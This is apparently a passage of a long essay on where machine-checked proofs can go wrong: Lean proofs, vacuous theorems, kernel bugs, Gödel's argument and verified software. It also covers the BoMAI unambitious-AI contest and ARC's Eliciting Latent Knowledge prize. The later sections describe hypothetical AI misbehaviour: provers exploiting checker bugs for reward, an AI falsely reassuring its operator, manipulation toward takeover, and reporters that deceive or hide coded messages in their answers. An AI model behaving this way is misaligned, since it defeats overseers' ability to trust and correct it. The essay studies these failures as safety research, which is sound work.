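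Others read the top-level statement and the definitions it depends on, which takes far less effort than reading the proof, and found them correct. Someone else had several AI models look for exploits and compare the statement with the intended theorem. The models found no problem, though a commenter pointed out that a model reading another model's deceptive text might start behaving deceptively too.

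With help from GPT-5.6, a reader extended the theorem by proving a bound for any number of observations and was satisfied with the formal statement. They then noticed that it covered latents you can recover from all the observations but one, when they had meant latents you can recover from any single observation. With two observations these are the same, so checking the new statement against Lorell's case would not have exposed the mistake. An example with three observations does. If the first two are independent random bits and the third records whether they differ, any two of the three determine the first bit, but the second alone gives no information about it. The reader has since proved bounds for both kinds of latent and for those in between.

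When the constant fell to 698, a review by Claude Opus 5 found another mismatch. The main theorem, which other people would import, still used 1771 because only an intermediate result had been updated. Claude also rebuilt the project from scratch and confirmed that the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's standard axioms.

### Why the errors have to be added together

One reader disliked that the theorem adds three errors together. They wanted to compare latents with equally good mediation, and to show that the best deterministic latent has redundancy errors at most some constant times those of the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5, prompted by a different reader, produced a counterexample that anyone can check by hand.

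The first observation, X, is a fair coin flip. The second, Y, is a copy of X that is flipped with probability q. The latent equals X with probability λ and is otherwise blank. In this example, q = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals X 1% of the time | 0.3644 | 0.00325 |
| Constant | 0.3681 | 0 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.325 |

The constant latent's mediation error is slightly above the limit of 0.3644, so the rule excludes it. A copy of X qualifies, but its redundancy error is 100 times that of the stochastic latent. No other qualifying deterministic latent does better. X and Y together have four possible outcomes, and dividing these into two or more groups always separates at least two pairs that share a value of X or of Y. Each separated pair adds half of 0.325 to the redundancy error. The ratio of the lowest deterministic error to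 the stochastic error is therefore 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks.

Unlike a deterministic latent, a stochastic latent can randomly mix two deterministic ones in any proportion, and so reach every level of mediation between them. This advantage almost disappears when the errors are added together, with totals of 0.3676 for the stochastic latent and 0.3681 for the constant latent.

The stronger version fails only narrowly. If the deterministic latent is allowed a mediation error 0.004 higher than the stochastic one's, the constant latent qualifies, and it has no redundancy error. The reader accepted that the original version was false and began work on a weaker one.

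## Machine-checked proofs: errors they catch and errors they miss

Lean had checked the steps of Lorell's proof about natural latents, so readers could accept it after checking only the statement. To use a proof checker, a person or an AI system writes definitions, axioms, a statement and a proof in a formal language. In Lean, a program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from what came before. If the kernel has no bugs, any statement whose proof it accepts follows from the definitions and axioms. A misplaced minus sign or a forgotten case makes the proof fail.

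The kernel can't test whether the axioms are true, or whether the statement is the one its author meant. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although no proof of it would pass.

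Anyone who tried to prove that statement would soon discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

### The missing clause in Gödel's argument

In a manuscript of 1970, the logician Kurt Gödel argued that if a God-like being is possible, it exists necessarily. His argument uses modal logic, in which "possibly" means in at least one world accessible from this one, and "necessarily" means in all of them. One property entails another if, necessarily, everything with the first also has the second. Gödel took the idea of a "positive" property as basic and laid down axioms for it. Three axioms and two definitions are enough to produce a contradiction:

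- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Any property that a positive property entails is also positive.
- A property is an essence of x if it entails every property that x has.
- x has necessary existence if, for each essence of x, something necessarily has that essence.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Every positive property applies to something in some accessible world. If a positive property applied to nothing in any of them, it would entail every property, including its own negation, because there would be no exceptions. Its negation would then be positive too, which the first axiom forbids.
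2. Necessary existence is positive, so some accessible world contains a thing x that has it.
3. Now consider the property of being different from itself. Nothing has this property, so it entails every property, including all those that x has. By Gödel's definition, it is an essence of x.
4. Since x has necessary existence, every world accessible from x's world must contain something that is different from itself. There is at least one such world, because step 1 applies in x's world too. But nothing can be different from itself.

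*Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) recounts that the logician Dana Scott added a clause while transcribing the argument, requiring that an essence of x also be a property that x has. Since x is not different from itself, the third step fails in Scott's version, so he had removed the inconsistency without knowing it was there.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument* (2016) that the argument had been popular since the early 1970s, but nobody noticed its inconsistency until the automated theorem prover Leo-II detected it in 2013. They needed a long time to understand and verify the prover's output.

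Leo-II searches for proofs, whereas a checker only examines the proof it is given. Gödel's original axioms are contradictory, so anything follows from them. A checker would therefore have passed a formal version of his argument, and also a proof that no God-like being exists.

### A world with one thing in it

A very small example could have revealed a problem much earlier. Suppose there is only one world, accessible from itself, and it contains a single thing, g. If we treat properties that apply to the same things as the same property, there are just two: "full", which g has, and "empty", which g lacks. Only the full property can be positive, because the empty one entails its own negation.

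| | Scott's definition of essence | Gödel's definition of essence |
|---|---|---|
| Essences of g | Full | Full and empty |
| Does g have necessary existence? | Yes | No, because nothing has the empty property |
| Is necessary existence positive, as the axiom requires? | Yes, it is the full property | No, it is the empty property |

The other axioms also hold in this world. For example, being God-like means having every positive property, so it is the full property and therefore positive. Scott's axioms are therefore all true in this world, so they can't contradict each other. Gödel's axioms fail here. That doesn't prove them inconsistent, since a larger set of worlds might have satisfied them, but the table shows which definition is faulty.

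The example shows only that Scott's axioms are consistent. They have another awkward consequence called modal collapse, meaning that everything true is necessarily true. A one-world example can't reveal this problem, because whatever is true in its only world is true in every world. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) uses Lean to list the assumptions behind each result. Scott's conclusion and the collapse both need only one assumption about how worlds are related, that if one world is accessible from a second, the second is also accessible from the first. Weakening the modal logic to that one assumption while keeping the rest of the proof therefore doesn't avoid the collapse.

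When Benzmüller translated 30 files from the proof assistant Isabelle into Lean, he had a program compare all 548 pairs of statements to catch copying errors. He confirmed that the program worked by deliberately changing the Lean version and checking whether it reported the changes. He also had to add an assumption that the Isabelle version did not need, that worlds and individuals exist, because every type in Isabelle has at least one member, while a type in Lean may be empty.

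The collection also includes 35 statements that the original study had refuted. Six automated provers failed to prove any of them. A successful proof would have meant an error in the translation, the prover or the earlier refutation. None of these comparisons can establish that the formal axioms match what Gödel meant.

### Sixteen bugs in verified software

Programmers also use formal verification, especially for distributed systems, in which several computers have to cooperate even if some crash or messages get lost. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues) presents a method for building systems that are both practical and "provably correct".

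*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing the code of IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. Some could crash servers, return wrong results or invalidate the guarantees the proofs were supposed to give.

When somebody posted that summary to a mailing list on system safety, a reader thought it might mislead people and added a passage from the paper. According to the passage, quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code connecting a verified program to its surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they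 looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the search.

The study is good evidence for verification, since the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered. It is also a warning, because the bugs came from assumptions about everything else, such as how the operating system sends messages.

Specifications can also require too little or too much. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of whether a system guarantees that it will carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer has $100 and asks a server to add $10. The server adds it, but its reply gets lost, so the customer's computer sends the request again. If the specification requires only that the server carry out every message it receives, a balance of $120 is correct. If it requires that each request take effect at most once, the balance must be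 $110. A server can provably meet the first specification and still give the customer $10 too much. Running this case would show the designers which guarantee they had specified.

### A sign error in three manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. The next day, it withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

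None of the three failed manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because two of the three failed only through their dependence on the first, which leaves one independent error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error would more often than not have fallen in that group even if Lean made no difference. The better reason to trust Lean here is that its kernel will reject a step if the correct sign makes it invalid.

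OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify hypotheses. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that it wasn't surprising for one error to affect three papers, and that he suspected more errors would turn up.

A manuscript can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Of the 290 results that came with code, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls impressive in its own right. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily assume so.

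Even finding out what a theorem states can be hard. One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerned a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Lean's main library lacks some of the definitions needed to state that conjecture, and a draft of the statement takes more than 10,000 lines. This may help explain why the manuscript had no code.

The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding its statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. This is reasonable evidence against some errors, because a list that left out a group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against errors that make the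 theorem easier to prove, such as an overly narrow definition of "simple group".

Sometimes the check is hard to repeat. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the company's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran out of memory trying to compile it, and declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

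### Theorems about nothing

A theorem is vacuous if nothing can satisfy its assumptions. "If x is below 0 and above 0, then 1 = 2" is a true statement, and Lean will accept a proof of it. The contradiction is obvious here, but it may be hard to see when the assumptions fill several pages.

Consider again an agent with a stop button, for which finishing a task is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Someone assumes three things about it:

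- It always chooses the option that is worth most.
- It stops whenever its overseers press the button.
- Its overseers sometimes press the button.

The assumptions used to prove that the agent never harms anyone contradict each other. When the overseers press the button, the first assumption implies that the agent carries on, and the second implies that it stops. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the proof is valid, but the same assumptions can also be used to prove that the agent harms everyone.

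Trying to describe one such agent shows that no agent can satisfy both of the theorem's assumptions. When the overseers press the button, the agent must either carry on, which breaks the second assumption, or stop, which breaks the first.

Now suppose that stopping is worth 11 if the overseers have pressed the button. An agent that stops when they press it and otherwise finishes its task meets all three assumptions, so they no longer contradict each other and the proof of harmlessness fails. No other proof from these assumptions could replace it, because the agent's task might be to demolish an occupied house, which it would do whenever nobody pressed the button.

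A worked example in an alignment paper can show that a theorem's conditions can all be met, and so that the theorem is not vacuous, even if the example was meant only as an illustration. For instance, the unsure robot and the rational human in the off-switch game meet every condition of its theorem. The example should resemble the cases people care about, though. An agent with only one available action would satisfy many theorems about choosing well, but it would be a poor reason to think they apply to anything interesting.

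Contradictory assumptions occur in practice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. One problem required a sequence to have no period shorter than N. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so every sequence has a "period" of 0. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could solve the problem by proving a contradiction instead of doing the intended mathematics.

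Their automatic checks look for such contradictions and for concrete numbers that make a statement false. They also flag places where Lean's arithmetic differs from what people expect. For example, Lean treats 2/0 as 0, and it treats 2 - 3 as 0 in the natural numbers. The statement that (n - 5) + 5 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, because when n = 3 the left side is 0 + 5 = 5.

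The audit covered about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of the collections and produced 4,833 findings. In 398 of these, a computer could certify that the statement had a counterexample, was vacuous or had a similar fault. The rest include warnings that may turn out to be harmless, and the versions overlap, so these numbers don't give an error rate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found that such defects can raise a prover's score, because vacuous problems are too easy, or lower it, because false ones are impossible to prove.

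The geometry paper *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation can't rule out. The proof could be vacuous because the definitions fit no geometric object, or because a result it takes from the literature is false as written in Lean.

The mathematicians had a GPT-6-Astra agent attack the code for several hours, looking for a counterexample to one of the borrowed results or a proof of the conjecture in the next case up, which they believed was out of reach. Success at either would have shown that something was wrong. They then replaced the borrowed results one by one with Lean proofs. They point out that such a proof shows a result is true as written in Lean, but not that the Lean statement matches the one in the literature, so they read the main statements themselves and spot-checked the borrowed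 ones.

### When the checker is wrong

Occasionally the kernel itself has a bug. Openwall (2026) describes a supposed Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture that someone published on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted the disproof. Three days later, a researcher traced it to a bug in the kernel.

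According to the Lean (2026) release notes, a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. Comparator, the stricter tool that a reader later used on the natural latents proof, would not have prevented this. The Nanoda checker didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. A second checker is still worth using, because a false proof then has to exploit bugs in both checkers.

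Lean's developers fixed the kernel on the day of that diagnosis. Their next major fixes, in September, were for three more soundness problems they had found by using AI to attack the kernel. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such exploits because AI systems are good at finding them.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that a bug in older versions of Lean let a proof command report success without producing a properly checked theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had relied on it. A mathematician working honestly is unlikely to trigger this kind of bug by accident, but an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might find one without anyone intending it to.

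### Proofs about AI systems

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it. Tegmark and Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They pointed out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let a powerful AI they didn't trust search for the proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues described a general framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

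These parts correspond closely to the places where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs.

| Part of the framework | Where the bugs lay in verified software | An error that a valid proof can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Shim layer | The network, or the human at the off switch, behaves differently from the model |
| Safety specification | Specification | Harms's formula rewards ruin |
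| Verifier | Auxiliary tools | The kernel accepts a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture |

A machine-checked proof helps little if the specification is wrong, as it is in Harms's formula. Lean could confirm every step of a correct proof that the formula gives the ruinous AI a higher score than the obedient one.

Critics have focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complicated to model well enough, and that nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to apply such a model. A proof that an AI's advice will not harm anyone would depend on biology and human behaviour, unlike a proof that a program sorts a list.

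Supporters can reply that the framework doesn't need perfect prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to include uncertainty, and their verifier may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Designers can also begin with narrow tasks, where a good model is easier to build. Carey's proposal for a small, verified shutdown module similarly requires much less of the system to be correct.

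Some invented numbers help to compare the two positions. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and that in this case the proof guarantees nothing. The total chance of harm could then be as high as

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

or about 1%. A stronger proof that lowers the first figure to one in a billion hardly changes the total. Halving the chance that the model is wrong halves it. The critics are therefore right that a very small proven risk can give a false impression of safety. But 1% might still be much better than the risk from an unverified system, and the proof makes the designers write down their assumptions, so that other people can test them.

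Designers can make a model more reliable by including more possibilities in it, but this can make an assistant that relies on the model less useful. Suppose an assistant may give medical advice only if the advice is safe under every possibility in the model. If the model includes every undiagnosed allergy a patient could have, the assistant can't recommend any drug, but it would still meet the specification by saying nothing.

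An AI that does nothing is a useful test case for a specification. If it passes, the specification doesn't require the system to be of any use, and the designers have to decide whether they meant that. They can also test an AI that causes a harm the specification doesn't list. A specification that forbids only injury to patients would allow an assistant to publish their medical records, and a valid proof of safety would cover that assistant too.

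## Paying for counterexamples: two open contests

A proof checker can't assess whether a theorem's assumptions are plausible or whether its conclusion is worth having. Critics have to judge that, and some authors have paid them to do it. In early 2019 Michael Cohen, then at the Australian National University, presented a theorem about an AI that would not seek power, in a post now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He believed the theorem was correct but didn't want other researchers to cite it until readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, had looked for faults. He promised at least $365 in prizes if the post drew 25 comments or more.

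### An AI in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, start from a familiar worry about reinforcement learning. A capable enough AI that wants reward could get the most by taking control of whatever provides the reward. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is meant to remove the motive:

- BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards.
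- It works in episodes and cares only about the reward in the current one.
- Opening the door ends the episode, and every remaining step pays 0.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then BoMAI can gain no more reward for the episode. A second person, the explorer, sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions so that BoMAI can learn from the results.

BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory a year later, and these two hypotheses make identical predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an AI that believed the second would have a reason to get someone outside to seize power and edit the memory. Cohen said he took months to notice this problem.

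His remedy was to make the operator, before leaving the building, take a drug with some fixed probability that erases his recent memories. A model that predicts the computer's memory a year ahead has to simulate what the operator does outside, which depends on whether he remembers the episode. It has to assume one or the other, and redo some work when the assumption is wrong. BoMAI's prior (the probabilities it starts with) penalises slow models by a factor of β, between 0 and 1, for each computing step they use per episode.

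Suppose the operator takes the drug half the time and each wrong guess wastes 100 steps. The year-ahead model then wastes 50 steps per episode on average, however it guesses. With β = 0.9, the penalty for those steps makes the model about 194 times less probable at the start. If its greater simplicity also makes it a million times more probable, the penalty is too weak unless β is below about 0.76.

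The paper proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the human explorer would. It also proves that if β is small enough, and the models have enough spare computing time, then with probability 1 there is an episode after which BoMAI always plans with a harmless model. In such a model, nothing BoMAI changes outside the room affects its reward for the episode. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and it relies on four assumptions:

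- Prior support: the hypotheses that BoMAI considers include the true environment and the explorer's true behaviour.
- Useless computation: guessing wrongly about the amnesia always costs extra steps.
- No grue (originally "natural prior"): a model that follows one rule in the situations BoMAI meets and another rule elsewhere starts out less probable than a model with a single rule. "Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for a colour that is green until some date and blue afterwards.
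- Real-world simulation: the only short description of an accurate model is that it simulates some feature of the real world.

### Eight prizes

Cohen gave each assumption its own comment thread and paid $365 for eight comments. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano wrote six of them and earned $325 of that.

| Objection | Author | Prize | What it called into question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aliens could be short, accurate predictors | Dai | $120 | The third assumption and the theorem's relevance |
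| The prior barely penalises enormous lookup tables | Christiano | $90 | The theorem's relevance |
| An operator could carry dangerous ideas outside | Dai | $40 | The theorem's relevance |
| Simulated aliens could turn simple physics into fast approximations | Christiano | $35 | The third assumption and the theorem's relevance |
| "Benign" is the wrong word for this AI | Dai | $20 | The description of the result |
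| Answers that look good may not be good | Christiano | $20 | The AI's usefulness |
| BoMAI might simulate beings that suffer | cousin_it | $20 | The design |
| Simulating the operator's thoughts could make a wrong guess useful | David Krueger | $20 | The second assumption |

None of the eight found a false step in the proof.

### A lookup table that costs almost nothing

In the first version, a model's prior probability depended on the length of the shortest program that prints the model's description. The factor β penalized the steps the model took, but not the steps needed to print its description.

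Christiano worked out what this allows if simulating real physics takes at least 10^15 steps per episode and β is below 0.999. The true model is then penalized by a factor of at least e^(10^12) for being slow. A different program could compute the predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions, and print a fast model that just looks them up. The table would be enormous, but the program would be only slightly longer than the laws of physics, since it needs only those laws, a few instructions and the number N.

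The amnesia trick relies on the speed penalty, which has no effect unless N is so large that specifying it takes about a trillion bits. Even 10^100 episodes can be specified in a few characters, so the penalty would do nothing for as long as anyone could run the machine.

Cohen agreed. He remembered thinking about precomputed predictions but not how bad the problem was before the limit. The theorem still held, because N eventually gets large enough in the limit, but it no longer had any bearing on an AI that people might run. In the May 2019 version, the prior depends instead on the number of internal states in the machine that does the predicting. A large table now needs a machine with many states, and computing the table while running uses up the machine's allowance of steps.

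### Aliens inside the model

Dai's highest-paid objection started from the possibility that an ordinary computer needs exponential time to simulate quantum physics. The true model could then start with much less weight than other models, and Dai asked what BoMAI would believe in the meantime. One candidate is a simple simulated world in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants discover that someone is using their world's output as predictions, and they predict the operator's replies accurately until BoMAI relies on them. They then make a false prediction that leads BoMAI to print something that manipulates the operator and helps them take over our universe.

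This argument is about program length. Cohen replied that the aliens must use some method of prediction, and a model that ran the method directly would be faster. Dai answered that such a model might also be much longer, because it would have to spell out every shortcut that the aliens can discover. He compared the problem to programming a robot stranded on a distant planet to reach another star. The shortest program is probably a general intelligence with that goal, not a list of solutions to every problem the robot will meet on the way.

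The result depends heavily on β, as an example with invented numbers shows. One extra bit of length halves a model's prior probability. Suppose the designers choose β so that true physics, at 10^15 steps per episode, loses only 1,000 bits for being slow. The penalty is then one bit per trillion steps. If the aliens waste a billion steps, the penalty is a thousandth of a bit, and a program one bit shorter more than makes up for it.

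With β = 0.9, a billion steps add a penalty of about 152 million bits, which would probably exclude the aliens. But true physics now starts about 1.5 × 10^14 bits behind. If it predicts each episode 1,000 bits better than its rivals do, it needs about 150 billion episodes to catch up.

Dai therefore asked whether any value of β makes BoMAI both safe and clever enough to be useful. Cohen suggested starting with a very small value and raising it. Dai pointed out that this still requires knowing where the dangerous range begins, because one overshoot could be fatal. They did not settle the question.

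Cohen had counted on the third assumption to exclude such models, since the aliens follow one rule until BoMAI relies on them and another afterwards. Dai gave a reason to think the assumption is false for some values of β. During the exchange, Cohen wrote that he might need to restrict the assumption to small values of β, and the May version includes that restriction.

Christiano's $35 comment strengthened the argument. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a fast approximation takes many more. A model that contains the approximation needs all of those extra bits, but the aliens need only n bits, plus whatever it takes to specify their own world, because they can derive the approximation by reasoning.

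The objection doesn't refute the theorem. As Christiano explained, the aliens' model loses probability each time it makes a false prediction, so the aliens can cause trouble only finitely many times, but one success might be enough. He also argued that the theorem didn't need the amnesia, because any model that leads BoMAI to act on a false prediction gets ruled out in the same way. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't depend on dangerous mistakes along the way. That is a better goal, but the theorem as stated also holds for an AI that makes such mistakes.

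### What the smaller objections changed

Dai objected to Cohen's original term, "benign", because a BoMAI that could hack the operator's mind to get full reward would do so. Cohen changed the title to "unambitious", a word that came up in the discussion. In the same comment, Dai asked what BoMAI would say if the operator asked whether their symptoms needed emergency treatment. If they did, a truthful answer would send the operator out of the room and end the episode. In an episode of ten steps, each worth up to 1, a truthful BoMAI would earn 1, while one that falsely reassured the operator could earn 10.

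Dai offered this as a counterexample to the paper's statement that BoMAI would keep doing "whatever task we wanted". Cohen admitted to being "a bit sloppy", but the May version still has the phrase, though it adds a section acknowledging that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference.

Krueger's more technical objection was that an operator in the room thinks about the future, so a model that predicts the operator may have to simulate some of it anyway. Work done on a wrong guess might then be useful. Cohen answered that the assumption holds as long as some of the work is wasted, which seems right in most cases. The commenters could not prove it in general, and one of them imagined a world where it would be false.

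The 2020 AAAI conference version has a completely different prior and no amnesia. It replaces the second and third assumptions with one about how much memory the models need, which the researchers tested empirically. Cohen credited Christiano for the change of prior in May 2019 but gave no reason for this later change. Still, within a year he had dropped both assumptions that the prize-winning comments attacked.

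### Two reporters and a diamond

The second contest was about a problem nobody claimed to have solved. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a company that trains an AI to predict what its cameras will show, then looks for plans that lead to good footage. Some plans would tamper with the cameras. The AI may represent the tampering internally, but the predicted footage looks fine. The problem, ELK for short, is to get the AI to report what it knows.

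The usual example is a diamond in a vault, filmed by a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts the video. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions about what is happening. Developers train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

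| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training on the first row can't separate them, and people can't reliably label the second row. If the human simulator is also simpler and faster, training will probably produce it.

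### Builder and breaker

Christiano and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded. Their report proceeds as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest one. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. The builder then changes the proposal or argues that the situation is impossible.

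The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to play builder. An entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, forcing the breaker to specify something new. A proposal that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC could also post new counterexamples during the contest, which later entries had to handle.

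In the existing counterexamples, honest translation could be more complex and slower than human simulation by any margin. The AI might predict what a person would believe before it worked out the truth. After some kinds of tampering, no further test would reveal that anything was wrong. ARC also warned entrants that a general strategy for the breaker is to assume that the reporter does whatever scores best in training.

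### Answers used as a code

In the diamond example, the translator's answers vary and the simulator's do not, so several entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that would produce the same video, then describes that situation. Its answers vary but are unrelated to what happened to the diamond. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best of these entries got only an honourable mention.

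A more popular idea was to reward answers that help a second AI do something, such as guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers are hard to use for this, but a reporter can use its answers as a code. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no questions that people can't check, and the true answer to each is yes 90% of the time. Honest answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or 9.4 bits in all, while a reporter that ignores the truth can send up to 20 bits. Once the second AI learns the code, the dishonest reporter gets the higher reward.

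Entrants replied by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other, which makes a code much harder to use. The breaker responded that some facts would still be unconstrained, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers can leave out obviously irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is possible, the video also leaves open whether it happened and what it was, so the reporter can hide its code in answers about the tampering. ARC thought this counterexample relied on a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave these entries prizes.

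### Answers that change smoothly

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that the reporter be continuous, meaning that its answers shouldn't change much when the world changes only a little. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched vault. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and that time halves with each new attempt. By the tenth, it takes 1/512 of a second, and the whole movement falls between two frames.

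The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and a direct translator reports both. A human simulator reports the first nine but says the diamond is safe in the tenth. Penalising abrupt changes in answers should therefore favour the direct translator.

Applying the penalty requires measuring how much the world has changed, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one short word, so an honest reporter is penalised for changing its answer between two nearly identical states. If the video looks the same in both, a human simulator answers yes each time and avoids the penalty, so the rule favours the dishonest reporter.

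ARC also considered measuring smoothness through time. But a slight change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later, so that measure has jumps too. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoided such problems, though it didn't prove that none exists.

A third family of entries, closer to what many machine-learning researchers hope for, first trains a reporter for a simple predictor, where honesty may be the easiest policy. It then updates the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. ARC objected that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world. If extending honest translation to it takes 1,000 bits and adding a human simulator takes 200, training favors adding the simulator, even if the reporter was honest until then.

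### What $274,000 bought

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, about 750 times what Cohen paid, but did not award the $50,000 prize to anyone.

ARC wrote that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". The convergence could mean that the problem has few natural approaches, or that people who had all read the same long report tended to think along its lines. One entrant later took seriously the suggestion that the contest had reduced independent thinking about alignment. If so, the 197 proposals are much weaker evidence that the good ideas have run out than 197 separate attempts would be.

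The same entrant said that most of the value came from seeing the builder-breaker method in use and working out why a training strategy might produce a human simulator. The entrant also found the report long and dense, and knew people who couldn't tell how a solution would fit into a larger plan for safe AI. ARC was willing to pay for ideas that weren't new, and had said that one of the contest's main purposes was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. The contest served that purpose better than the convergence suggests.

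### Who decides that a proposal is broken

Cohen decided how much to pay for each objection to his own theorem. He had an obvious reason to play down the serious ones, yet he awarded $245 of the $365 to the arguments about the prior and the aliens, which he had conceded in part or not fully answered. Because the objections addressed a fixed theorem, readers could also say whether each one broke a step, an assumption or neither.

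ARC's entrants had a less definite standard to meet. ARC set the problem, acted as breaker and decided which counterexamples counted as new. It admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. In one case its counterexample had the same structure as an old one but wasn't technically the same, and ARC wasn't sure whether the entries deserved prizes. The $500 bounty on natural latents avoided such questions because it was for a proof of one stated conjecture.

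ARC published its counterexamples, so readers can at least judge them, and some are stronger than others. For proposals that compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, ARC admitted that the counterexample might need too much computation to be feasible, and that compression does make dishonesty harder. It gave these proposals prizes but still counted them as broken.

A worst-case counterexample is a fair test of a proposal that claims always to produce an honest reporter, but a less fair test of one that claims only to do so usually. Suppose one method fails in 10% of the situations developers are likely to meet and another in 60%. Both count as broken in the builder-breaker game, but a developer who has to train a system next month should choose the first. The entrant made a similar complaint and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of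 disaster.

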